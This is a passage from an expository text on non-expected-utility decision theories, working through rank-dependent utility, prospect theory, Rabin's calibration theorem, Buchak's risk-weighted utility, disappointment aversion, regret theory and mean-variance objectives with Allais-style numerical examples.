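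The squared-probability rule from the first section is the case with w(p) = p² and linear utility. If one draw from a lottery reaches a given level with probability p, two independent draws both reach it with probability p², so the rule values the lottery at the expected value of the *worse* of two draws. Any *convex* w, such as p², grows steeper as p rises and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Sarver cites a 1987 theorem by Chew, Karni and Safra that a rank-dependent agent dislikes every change that spreads out a lottery's payments but keeps their mean the same if and only if u is concave and w is convex (either may be linear).

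Other researchers questioned some of the mathematics in Quiggin's original derivation. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, showed that a small change to the axioms makes the result correct.

### The Allais choices with squared probabilities

Let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let w(p) = p².

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
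|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

The agent chooses A and D, as many people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D. In each choice, the riskier lottery's chance of winning is one percentage point lower. Reducing this chance from 100 to 99 per cent lowers its weight by 0.0199, but reducing it from 11 to 10 per cent lowers its weight by only 0.0021.

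More generally, if the utility of 5 million is k, the agent chooses A and D when

w(0.11) − w(0.10) < (k − 1)w(0.10) < 1 − w(0.99).

With squared probabilities, k must be between 1.21 and 2.99. Square-root utility meets this condition, with k about 2.24, but linear utility does not. Linear utility can be enough when the prizes are closer together. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the first choice is between 2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. Sarver uses linear utility and a weighting function equivalent to w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p). The lottery in the first choice is then worth about 2,178, less than the certain 2,400. In the second choice, the chance of 2,500 is worth about 454 and the chance of 2,400 about 450.

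### What remains of independence

Rank-dependent utility keeps part of the independence axiom. In Fishburn and Wakker's horse race, bet f pays $3, $0 or $7 depending on whether horse 1, 2 or 3 wins, and bet g pays $3, $1 or $5. Suppose the horses are equally likely to win, and the agent has linear utility and squares the probabilities.

Choosing f over g loses $1 if horse 2 wins, the worst result, and gains $2 if horse 3 wins, the best. With the weights above, the change is worth −5/9 + 2/9 = −3/9, so g is better. If both bets pay $4 on horse 1 instead of $3, the order of the results stays the same and g is better by the same amount. But if both pay $8 on horse 1, horse 3 becomes the middle result and its weight rises to 3/9. The change is now worth −5/9 + 6/9 = 1/9, so f is better.

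The sure-thing principle forbids this reversal because the bets still have the same outcome for horse 1. Rank-dependent utility relies on a weaker axiom, *comonotonic independence*. It requires a preference to stay the same when a shared outcome is changed, but only if a single ordering of the states from worst to best fits all the options both before and after the change. Wakker attributes the term, short for "common monotonic", to the economist David Schmeidler.

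In Savage's table of Allais tickets, B pays less on ticket 1 than on tickets 12 to 100, while C pays more on ticket 1 than on those tickets. No single ordering of the tickets by payoff fits both B and C, so comonotonic independence does not constrain one choice given the other.

### Yaari's dual theory and conditional value at risk

Yaari's dual theory is rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x, so any risk aversion in it comes from the weighting function. Its central axiom, as the Experimental Economics Center (2006) states it, is that if one lottery is better than another, mixing the payments of each with those of a third lottery at matching ranks must not reverse the preference. For example, mixing a sure 5 half and half with an even chance of 11 or nothing gives an even chance of 8 or 2.5. With squared probabilities, the sure 5 is worth 5, the gamble 2.75 and the mixture 3.875, halfway between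 the two.

In this theory, multiplying all payments by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes a preference. A poor man and a rich man with the same weighting function would therefore put the same price on Bernoulli's ticket. Bernoulli could explain why the poor man should sell the ticket to the rich man by their difference in wealth alone, but this theory can explain it only if the two men weight probabilities differently.

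*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is a measure of risk from finance that also serves as an objective in reinforcement learning. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, for example the worst 5 per cent. If the boundary falls within an outcome, only the part of its probability needed to make up α counts. CVaR is the special case of Yaari's theory with

w(p) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and w(p) = (p − 1 + α)/α otherwise.

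At α = 1 this is the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. The table shows the results of applying both rules to the mining robot's policies.

| Policy | Expected return | Squared probabilities | CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near on both days | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deep on both days | 6 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Deep; then near after a find, deep after a failure | 5.5 | 3.88 | 3 |
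| One coin toss settles the seam for both days | 5 | 3.44 | 3 |
| A new coin toss each day | 5 | 3.30 | 2.5 |

For example, when the robot digs deep on both days, it has a ¼ chance of finding nothing and a ½ chance of finding 6 units. The worst half of its outcomes is split equally between finding nothing and finding 6 units, so the average of that half is 3 units.

Under squared probabilities, the single coin toss is worse than both of the policies it mixes. Expected utility always ranks a mixture between its parts, so no utility function over histories can reproduce this ranking. Under any convex w, a mixture is worth no more than the average of its parts, but participants in the 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues tended to like mixtures.

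CVaR depends only on the worst cases. If digging deep on both days paid 1,000 instead of 12 when it went well, its CVaR in the table would still be 3. CVaR can therefore fail to rank a dominated lottery below the one that dominates it, though it never ranks the dominated lottery strictly higher.

It also never produces a strict preference for both A and D in Allais's problem with prizes of 1 and 5 million. At α = 0.05, A is worth 1 million and B 0.8 million, while C and D are both worth nothing, so the agent is indifferent between C and D. This still violates independence, which allows a tie between C and D only if A and B are also tied. Strictly preferring D requires α above 0.9025, while strictly preferring A requires α below 0.9025. The part of w above zero is a straight line, so it cannot give the last percentage point of probability more weight than the eleventh once both count. Yaari's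 theory allows both preferences. An agent that cubes the probabilities values B at about 974,000, so it chooses A. It also chooses D, which it values at 5,000, over C, which it values at 1,331.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Quiggin's method also repaired prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, introduced *cumulative prospect theory*, which divides outcomes into gains and losses relative to a *reference point*, usually the person's current position. It weights a gain according to the chance of doing at least that well and a loss according to the chance of doing at least that badly. A bet with one gain x and one loss y is worth

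w⁺(chance of x) v(x) + w⁻(chance of y) v(y).

The value function v flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains, a property called *loss aversion*. The two weighting functions can differ, so the weights in a bet with both gains and losses need not add up to 1. Ordinary rank-dependent utility has no reference point and requires w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these functions from the choices of 25 graduate students. They used v(x) = x^a for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^b for losses, with the weighting function

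w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

for gains and the same form for losses. The median estimates were 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ, with 0.69 in its place for losses. This curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. It gives a 1 per cent chance of a gain a weight of about 0.055, a 50 per cent chance 0.42 and a 99 per cent chance 0.91.

Extra weight on small chances can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at $78. They found a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95 per cent chance as bad as losing $84 for certain. They were therefore willing to take risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, but were cautious when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

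With these median estimates, the theory reproduces the Allais pattern for prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, but it predicts a preference for B over A when the prizes are 1 and 5 million. The estimates come from prizes of at most a few hundred dollars, so they may not apply to prizes in the millions. A value function that flattens out more at large sums could restore the preference for A.

The reference point helps explain another result. The students compared two gambles, each with even chances. In one, they would lose $20 or win $50. In the other, they would lose $50 or win a prize, and they named the prize that would make the two gambles equally attractive. The median answer was $112. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to all the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose, the median rose by only $37, to $149. Under Yaari's theory it would have risen by $70. A smooth utility function for total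 wealth cannot explain the smaller rise either, since $70 is a small part of most people's wealth. But prospect theory has no formal account of how people choose a reference point, so it cannot always predict how they will treat a new problem.

These theories all need probabilities, which are not always available. Schmeidler's version works without them by attaching weights directly to events. Laeven and Stadje (2023) combine known and unknown probabilities in two stages. First, the agent uses the known probabilities within each state of the world to calculate a rank-dependent value for that state. It then averages these values under every candidate set of probabilities for the states, adds a penalty to each average, and takes the lowest total. A larger penalty makes a candidate less likely to determine the result.

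### Rabin's calibration result

Matthew Rabin's theorem, mentioned earlier, comes from *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). If someone with a concave utility for wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000, however large the possible gain. Refusing the smaller bet at every level of wealth requires the value of an extra dollar to fall extremely fast as wealth grows.

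Let losing $100 from the person's current wealth cost 1 unit of utility. Since the person refuses the bet, gaining $110 adds at most 1 unit. Someone who is already $110 richer also refuses, so the next $110 adds no more than the last $100 did. By concavity, that $100 added at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, so no prize can add more than

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

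In the other direction, the first $110 of losses lowers utility by at least 1.1 units, and each further $110 lowers it by at least 10% more than the one before. The first nine losses, $990 in all, lower utility by at least 14.9 units. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers utility by more than any gain could raise it.

The argument works even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak cites another of Rabin's examples, in which a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. From a wealth of $340,000, this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

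One reply is to deny the premise. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses the first bet only if they own less than $1,100, so Rabin's calculation does not apply to them. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, also asks what the result implies about one person's preferences at one time. A refusal at today's wealth does not by itself show what the same person would do with another $100,000. However, there is some direct evidence for the premise. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment by James Cox and colleagues with 41 German students. Most preferred a sure amount to an even chance of €100 less or €110 more, for sure amounts from €3,000 to €110,000.

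Another reply is that the caution comes from probability weighting. With linear utility, a rank-dependent agent refuses to risk $100 for $110 on a 50–50 bet whenever w(½) is below 10/21, or about 0.476. Refusing that bet has no absurd consequences for large bets. In Sarver's example, w(½) is 0.4, so the agent accepts a 50–50 bet whenever the possible gain is at least one and a half times the possible loss. It refuses to risk $100 for $125 but will risk $10,000 for $16,000.

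This explanation works less well if the agent already faces other risks. Under squared probabilities, the bet on losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −$47.50 by itself. But if the agent's income this year is equally likely to be any amount within $10,000 of its average, adding the bet raises the value of the agent's whole position by about $4.45, close to the bet's expected value of $5. The outcomes' ranks depend mostly on income, so winning or losing the bet changes them little. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, prove that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general alternatives to expected utility. A rank-dependent agent can still refuse the bet if it considers the bet in isolation, which economists call *narrow framing*.

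Rabin favoured loss aversion as the explanation. Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out that expected utility avoids the problem if utility depends on income instead of final wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard this as another form of reference dependence, because the same final wealth can then have different utilities.

They tested these explanations with 77 students in Rotterdam, 88 per cent of whom refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. They then measured each student's probability weights and raised the chance of winning until, according to rank-dependent utility, the gain and the loss had equal weight. The chance of winning now averaged 63 per cent, but 74 per cent of students still refused. They also offered the students the same final amounts in two ways. When students first received €11 and could then accept a bet to lose €10 or gain €11, 78 per cent refused. When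 they first received €1 and could then choose between a further €10 for certain and a gamble on €21 or nothing, 62 per cent took the certain €10. Describing one result as a loss made people more cautious, which neither a curved utility for final wealth nor rank-dependent weights can explain.

### Buchak's case for a separate attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses Rabin's result and the Allais choices to argue that rational people may weight outcomes by their rank, whereas Quiggin and Kahneman and Tversky wanted to describe what people do. According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preference but denies that it is necessary.

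Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* has the same formula as Quiggin's theory, with a *risk function* r in place of the weighting function w. The probabilities can be the agent's own degrees of belief.

Buchak compares two people who prefer $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain these preferences only by assigning both people a concave utility function. This fits Alice's reasons but not Bob's, and it leads to wrong predictions about Bob's other choices, as Rabin's examples show.

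Buchak argues that Bob's preference reflects a part of practical reasoning that expected utility leaves out. After judging how much they value each result and how likely each action is to produce it, a person must still decide whether it is better to secure something moderately good or to pursue something excellent that may not happen. Expected utility theory requires everyone to settle this by maximising the average, but Buchak sees no more reason for a single correct answer here than for a single correct set of desires. On her account, the risk function measures how a person pursues their goals as a whole, and is neither a belief nor a desire.

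To show that this attitude is distinct from the others, Buchak describes four comparisons between bets on a coin.

| First bet: heads, tails | Second bet: heads, tails | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | $0, $170 | Equally good |
| $110, $150 | $100, $170 | Equally good |
| $10, $50 | $0, $70 | Equally good |
| $110, $50 | $100, $70 | Second is better |

Under expected utility, the first two rows show that going from $0 to $10 adds as much utility as going from $100 to $110. Given the third row, an expected utility maximizer must then be indifferent in the fourth. But someone with linear utility and r(½) = ⅓ has the preferences in the table. In the first three rows, the extra $10 improves the worse result, which has a weight of ⅔, and makes up for losing $20 from the better one. In the last row, the extra $10 improves the better result and the $20 comes from the worse one. Buchak compares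 this with a view about fairness on which taking $20 from a rich person to give $10 to a poor one may be acceptable, but the reverse is not.

Buchak's axioms rule out the interpretation that Bob is simply a pessimist who thinks the bad result more likely. They require that if a person would rather receive the better of two prizes on one event than on another, the preference holds whatever the prizes are. Together with comonotonic consistency of trade-offs and her other axioms, this condition determines unique probabilities and a unique risk function, and fixes the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

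### Objections to risk-weighted utility

Richard Pettigrew argues that an agent who departs from expected utility has preferences that do not match its own estimates of value. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) summarises the worry. Suppose Bob values money linearly but squares the probabilities, so he takes a sure $30 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble brings $50 on average. If the aim is to get as much value as possible, it seems odd to reject the option with the higher estimate. Buchak can answer that estimating how much value an act will produce does not settle how well it serves a person's aims. Bob cares how likely he is to end up with nothing, and the $50 average does not show that. The disagreement is then about whether a rational person may care about this likelihood when the utilities already include everything they value in the results.

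Pettigrew would instead keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes, which faces the earlier objection that redescription can excuse almost any preference.

Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, raises the difficulty that the value of a bet depends on what other bets the person holds. If Bob has no other bets, a ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $25 to him, and so is one that pays $100 on tails. Together they are worth $100, because one of them is sure to pay. If he already has the first ticket, he should pay up to $75 for the second. This is a reasonable way to value insurance, but it means he cannot value one bet without considering the others.

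Someone who seeks risk can take a certain loss by ignoring their other bets. With r(p) = √p, each ticket is worth about $71 by itself, so a person who judged them separately might pay $60 for each and spend $120 to receive $100. Buchak replies that her theory does not recommend this. Once the person has the first ticket, the second adds only about $29, so they should refuse to pay $60 for it. Briggs also discusses arguments that a sequence of choices can lead such a person to a bad result.

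The reply about tickets makes it harder for the theory to explain why people refuse small bets. If Bob must consider his bets together, he should probably also consider them together with the other risks in his life. The earlier calculation with uncertain income suggests that he would then accept many of the small bets whose refusal helped to motivate the theory. Repeating a bet has a similar effect. Under squared probabilities, Bob refuses a single even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but a package of 200 independent bets of this kind is worth about $162 to him. He can refuse each bet only by treating it as a separate decision, and Buchak's formula does not specify when he should do so. This objection applies less to the Allais choices, since few people face other risks large enough to make a guaranteed million unimportant.

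## Theories based on disappointment, regret and variance

The squared-probability rule ranks the mining robot's single coin toss below both of the policies it mixes. Another family of theories allows the Allais choices but never ranks a mixture of two policies above both or below both.

### Betweenness

The *betweenness* axiom requires that if P ≻ Q, every mixture of the two is worse than P and better than Q, and that if P ∼ Q, every mixture is as good as either. Independence implies betweenness, but not vice versa. In the probability triangle, betweenness makes indifference curves straight lines, but their slopes can differ.

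Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, gives two practical reasons to want a mixture of two options to rank between them. If players rank some mixtures below the strategies they mix, a game may have no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). And someone who ranks a mixture above both of its parts would want to randomize again after the draw, because they would then hold only one of the parts.

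The simplest theory in this family that goes beyond expected utility is *weighted utility*, due to the economist Soo Hong Chew. It gives each outcome a weight w(x) as well as a utility v(x), and the value of a lottery is

V = Σ p(x)w(x)v(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

With equal weights, weighted utility is expected utility. The weight of an outcome depends on the outcome itself, not on its rank in the lottery as in rank-dependent theories. Suppose the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 0.645 and 1, and winning nothing has eleven times the weight of either prize. Allais's A is then worth 0.645 and B 0.613, while C is worth 0.0072 and D 0.0100, so the agent chooses A over B and D over C. This example rescales the fanning formula given earlier, whose indifference lines all meet at one point outside the triangle. Chew and Epstein (1989) note in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected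 Utility Theories* that the lines of any weighted utility agent meet in this way, and that equal weights move the meeting point to infinity, which makes the lines parallel. The theory violates stochastic dominance unless w(x)[v(x) − v(y)] rises with x for every y.

Dekel worked out what betweenness allows in general. Take one indifference line in the triangle, ignore the others, and fill the triangle with lines parallel to it. Some expected utility maximiser has exactly those indifference lines, and therefore a utility function. Repeating this for every line gives a family of functions u(x, v), one for each level of value v. If each function runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the value of a lottery is the v that solves

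Σ p(x)u(x, v) = v.

A lottery's value is thus its expected utility, calculated with the utility function assigned to that value. Besides betweenness, Dekel assumes a complete and transitive ordering with a best and a worst outcome, a form of continuity, and a weak requirement that better prizes improve simple gambles. Together, these axioms guarantee that the agent respects stochastic dominance.

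Chew and Epstein describe which part of the sure-thing principle survives under betweenness. Suppose that replacing the prizes on some tickets with one fixed amount leaves a lottery exactly as good as before. The sure-thing principle requires this to remain true whatever the other tickets pay, while betweenness requires it only when the change to the other tickets leaves the original lottery equally good. In Savage's table, changing tickets 12 to 100 from a million to nothing makes every option much worse, so the weaker condition does not require the two choices to match. Rank-dependent theories weaken the principle in a different way, and expected utility is the only theory that belongs to both families.

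### Disappointment aversion

Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of *disappointment aversion* satisfies betweenness and adds only one number, β, to expected utility. An outcome disappoints if its utility is no higher than the value of the lottery that produced it, and disappointing outcomes have 1 + β times the usual weight. The value v of a lottery solves

v = [Σ p(x)u(x) over the other outcomes + (1 + β) Σ p(x)u(x) over disappointing outcomes] / [1 + β × chance of disappointment].

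Sarver rearranges this as

v = expected utility − β Σ p(x)[v − u(x)], summed over disappointing outcomes,

so the agent subtracts β times the average shortfall. A positive β makes the agent averse to disappointment, and a negative β makes it seek elation.

Since v appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess which outcomes disappoint and then check the guess. In the common ratio problem with u(x) = x and β = 1, if only winning nothing disappoints, the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has a value of 0.8 × 4,000 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 2,667. This is between 0 and 4,000, so the guess was right. The other formula gives the same answer, an expected value of 3,200 less 0.2 × 2,667 ≈ 533. The agent therefore prefers $3,000 for certain, which cannot disappoint. In the second choice, both options will probably disappoint. The 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 800 / 1.8 ≈ 444 and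 the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is worth 750 / 1.75 ≈ 429, so the agent takes the larger prize. With linear utility, any β above ⅓ produces both preferences.

In the triangle for these prizes, the indifference line through the sure $3,000 has a slope of 6. The lines become flatter in both directions, with slopes close to 3 near the worst and best outcomes. They fan out below the sure amount and fan in above it. The segment joining the two options in each choice has a slope of 4, so the agent rejects the extra risk near the sure $3,000 and accepts it near the worst outcome.

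The theory fits choices over Allais's own prizes less easily. If the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and k, preferring A to B requires β to exceed 10k − 11. With k = 1.2, a β just above 1 is enough. With square-root utility, β must be above 11.3, which gives a disappointing result more than twelve times the usual weight. A much smaller β is enough for Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, where linear utility with any β between 0.38 and 4.05 gives the usual answers.

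The theory also explains why someone would refuse Rabin's small bet, without implying absurd choices about large ones. With linear utility and β = 1, an agent with no other risks accepts a 50–50 bet of any size if the gain is more than twice the loss, and refuses it if the gain is less than that.

### Local utility functions

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, dropped independence without replacing it with a particular axiom. He asked how much of the standard analysis still holds if preferences are merely *smooth*, meaning that the value of a lottery has a well-defined rate of change as its probabilities change.

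Near any lottery F, an agent with smooth preferences ranks very small changes as an expected utility maximiser would, using a *local utility function* U(x; F). This is because a smooth function is approximately linear over small changes, and a value that is linear in the probabilities is an expected utility. The local utility function may differ from one lottery to another, and expected utility is the special case in which it is the same for all of them.

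One local function cannot reliably rank two lotteries that are far apart. But we can move from one lottery to the other in tiny steps, evaluate each step with the local function that applies there, and add up the results to get the exact difference in value. Conditions that hold for every local function therefore lead to conclusions about large changes. The agent respects stochastic dominance if and only if every local utility function is increasing. It dislikes every change that spreads out payments around the same mean if and only if every local function is concave. One agent is more risk averse than another if and only if its local functions are more concave everywhere. Economists can thus keep many of their theorems, but they have to check the conditions for a whole family of functions.

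Smoothness alone rules out very little behaviour, so Machina added the hypothesis that the local utility function becomes more concave as the lottery improves. This makes the indifference curves fan out over the whole triangle. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, derives four experimental patterns from it. The first two are the common consequence effect and the common ratio effect, which can occur even when no prize is certain. Kahneman and Tversky found that 86 per cent of subjects preferred a 90 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 45 per cent chance of $6,000, but 73 per cent preferred a 0.1 per cent chance of $6,000 to a 0.2 per cent chance of $3,000. The third is strong sensitivity to changes in the chance of an unlikely, extreme outcome. The fourth appears when experimenters measure utility by asking subjects what sure amount they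 value as much as a gamble. Under expected utility, the resulting curve should not depend on the chance used in the questions, but higher chances produced higher curves.

Explaining so much with one assumption was a considerable achievement, but later data fit the assumption less well. Machina showed that it is equivalent to the common consequence effect, which was often strongly reversed in the 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues. The method also requires smoothness, which excludes some of the leading theories. Chew and Epstein point out that rank-dependent utility generally lacks the required smoothness. Disappointment aversion has a kink where an outcome starts to disappoint, and Dekel constructed a preference that satisfies betweenness but has no smooth representation.

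### Cautious expected utility

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) replaces independence with *negative certainty independence*. Suppose an agent finds a lottery P at least as good as a sure amount x. If we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the mixture containing P must still be at least as good as the one containing x. Mixing removes the certainty of x, so it should not make x more attractive. The axiom allows the usual Allais reversal and forbids the opposite one, choosing B and C.

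Suppose an agent's preferences over money are complete, transitive and continuous, and it prefers more money to less. The agent satisfies this axiom exactly when it has a set of utility functions and values each lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent under any of them. Two functions are enough to produce the common ratio effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8.

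| Lottery | Certainty equivalent, first function | Certainty equivalent, second function | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent that used only the first function would choose the $3,000 option both times, and one that used only the second would choose the $4,000 option both times. The reversal occurs because a different function gives the lowest certainty equivalent in each choice. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every function, so taking the lowest one never reduces its value. If every function in the set were a power of x, the most concave would always give the lowest certainty equivalent, and the theory would reduce to expected utility.

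The set of functions can also come from an incomplete preference, like that of the competition entrant who could not decide what the weekend in the city was worth. Suppose such an agent takes the sure amount whenever its functions rank a lottery and a sure amount differently. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that exactly one complete preference extends the original and follows this rule, and that it is a cautious expected utility preference with the same functions.

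Disappointment aversion is a special case when β is positive. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) uses one utility function for each possible benchmark z, equal to u(x) up to the benchmark and (u(x) + βz)/(1 + β) above it. In the earlier example, benchmarks of 2,000 and 3,000 both value the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 at 2,800. The lowest value is 2,667, at a benchmark of 2,667, which matches the solution of Gul's equation. This makes the theory easier to apply because, if the available options include all their mixtures, the best option for a disappointment-averse agent is also best for some expected utility maximiser with a more concave utility. In a standard investment problem, the disappointment-averse agent therefore puts less money into the risky asset than an expected utility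 maximiser with the same u.

The results of the McGranaghan experiment fit poorly with both families. If a person finds a gamble exactly as good as a sure $15, betweenness and cautious expected utility both require that person to find a mixture of the two exactly as good as the $15. Participants should therefore have named the same prize to make the gamble match the $15 as to make the mixture match it, but on average they named a much smaller prize for the mixture.

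### Regret theory

All the theories so far attach a value to each lottery separately. *Regret theory*, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 independently of Bell, compares options in pairs. If option A pays a(s) and option B pays b(s) when ticket s is drawn, A is at least as good as B when

Σ p(s)Ψ(a(s), b(s)) ≥ 0.

Here Ψ(x, y) measures the advantage of getting x when the other option would have given y, and Ψ(y, x) = −Ψ(x, y). If Ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the rule is expected utility. The rule represents regret when one large gap counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it.

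For instance, let Ψ be the squared difference in utility, negative if the option did worse, and let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. Allais's A beats B, because 0.01 × 1² is more than 0.10 × 0.2². If C and D use separate draws, D beats C by about 0.129 to 0.099. Regret cannot produce this reversal when a single draw from Savage's tickets settles both options, because comparing the options ticket by ticket satisfies the sure-thing principle.

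It gives up transitivity. Consider three options on three equally likely tickets, with Ψ now the signed square of the difference in payments.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 10 |

X pays 10 less than Y on two tickets and 20 more on the third. Since 20² is greater than 10² + 10², X is preferred to Y. For the same reason, Y is preferred to Z and Z to X. No assignment of values to the three options can represent this cycle. All three offer the same chances of the same payments, so regret theory is inconsistent with the assumption that only final probabilities matter. If we add 1 to every payment of Y, Y stochastically dominates X, but X is still preferred because 19² = 361 is greater than 11² + 11² = 242.

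Using separate draws for the options removes some of these difficulties. Options with the same probabilities then tie, and the rule satisfies dominance and betweenness, but cycles remain possible. As Dekel notes, Peter Fishburn studied pairwise rules of this kind without assuming transitivity. Adding transitivity gives weighted utility, for which Ψ(x, y) = w(x)w(y)[v(x) − v(y)].

### Mean and variance

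In finance, a common way to score an investment is its expected return minus a penalty of λ times its variance. Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted the same *mean-variance objective* for policies. It is a strange theory of preference, but it qualifies as one because it ranks every pair of options and produces no cycles.

Suppose λ = 1 and a lottery pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, so it scores 1 − 9 = −8. Receiving nothing for certain scores 0. The agent therefore turns down a free lottery ticket that cannot lose it money, which violates stochastic dominance. It would accept the ticket only if the chance of winning 10 were above 90 per cent.

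Variance counts a result far above the mean as just as undesirable as one equally far below it. Machina's local utility functions show where this causes trouble. For the mean-variance objective, the local function at a lottery with mean μ is

U(x) = x − λx² + 2λμx.

Raising a prize that is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean makes the lottery worse. With λ = 1, that threshold is half a unit above the mean. The objective never ranks a dominated lottery higher if all possible payments lie within a range of 1/(2λ). The same is true if every return has a normal distribution, because one normal distribution can dominate another only if it has the same variance and a higher mean. In the normal case, the objective agrees with expected utility for the function −e^(−2λx). Both conditions may fail when there is a rare large success, like the robot's two good days in the deep seam.

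Betweenness also fails. With λ = 1, a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of 2 or 0 both score 0, but an even mixture of the two scores −0.25. The mixture's variance is higher than the average variance of its parts because their means differ.

This theory drops independence but still cannot explain the usual Allais choices, A over B and D over C. With prizes in millions, the first requires λ above 0.27 and the second requires λ below 0.18. Between those values the agent chooses B and C, the opposite of the usual reversal. In the common ratio problem, too, no λ produces the usual answers and some values produce the reverse. A penalty on variance is therefore a poor model of the caution that Allais described, even though both involve a dislike of risk.

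The table compares the theories on the assumption that more money is always better. "Separate draws" means the property holds only when each option has its own draw.

| Theory | Transitivity | Stochastic dominance | Betweenness | What remains of independence | Allows A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Kept | Kept | Kept | All of it | No |
| Rank-dependent utility | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Comonotonic independence | Yes |
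| Weighted utility | Kept | Kept with suitable weights | Kept | Betweenness and a condition linking the indifference lines | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | Kept | Kept | Kept | Independence for mixtures that do not change which outcomes disappoint | Yes |
| Smooth preferences | Kept | Kept if every local utility function is increasing | Not required | Independence for very small changes, approximately | Yes |
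| Cautious expected utility | Kept | Kept | Not required | Negative certainty independence | Yes |
| Regret theory | Dropped | Separate draws | Separate draws | The sure-thing principle | Separate draws |
| Mean-variance | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Only the approximate version for very small changes | Not with Allais's prizes |

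## Whether a rational agent may violate independence

Someone who chooses A over B and D over C in Allais's problem makes two separate choices, and neither has to do any harm. The main argument that such preferences are irrational concerns choices made in sequence. An agent that violates independence can make a plan, learn something the plan already accounted for, and then want to depart from the plan.

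### A plan the agent will not want to keep

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits one of the first versions of the argument to Howard Raiffa. The agent draws a ball at 9.00 from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize. If it is white, the agent chooses at 9.05 between 1 million for certain and the gamble G from Allais's problem, a 10/11 chance of 5 million. At 8.55, before the draw, the agent announces which it will choose if the ball is white.

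Raiffa asked whether the choice at 9.05 should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether the announcement should differ from the choice. Anyone who answers no to both must satisfy independence. If an orange ball pays 1 million, announcing the million amounts to choosing Allais's A, and announcing the gamble to choosing B. If an orange ball pays nothing, the same announcements amount to choosing C and D respectively.

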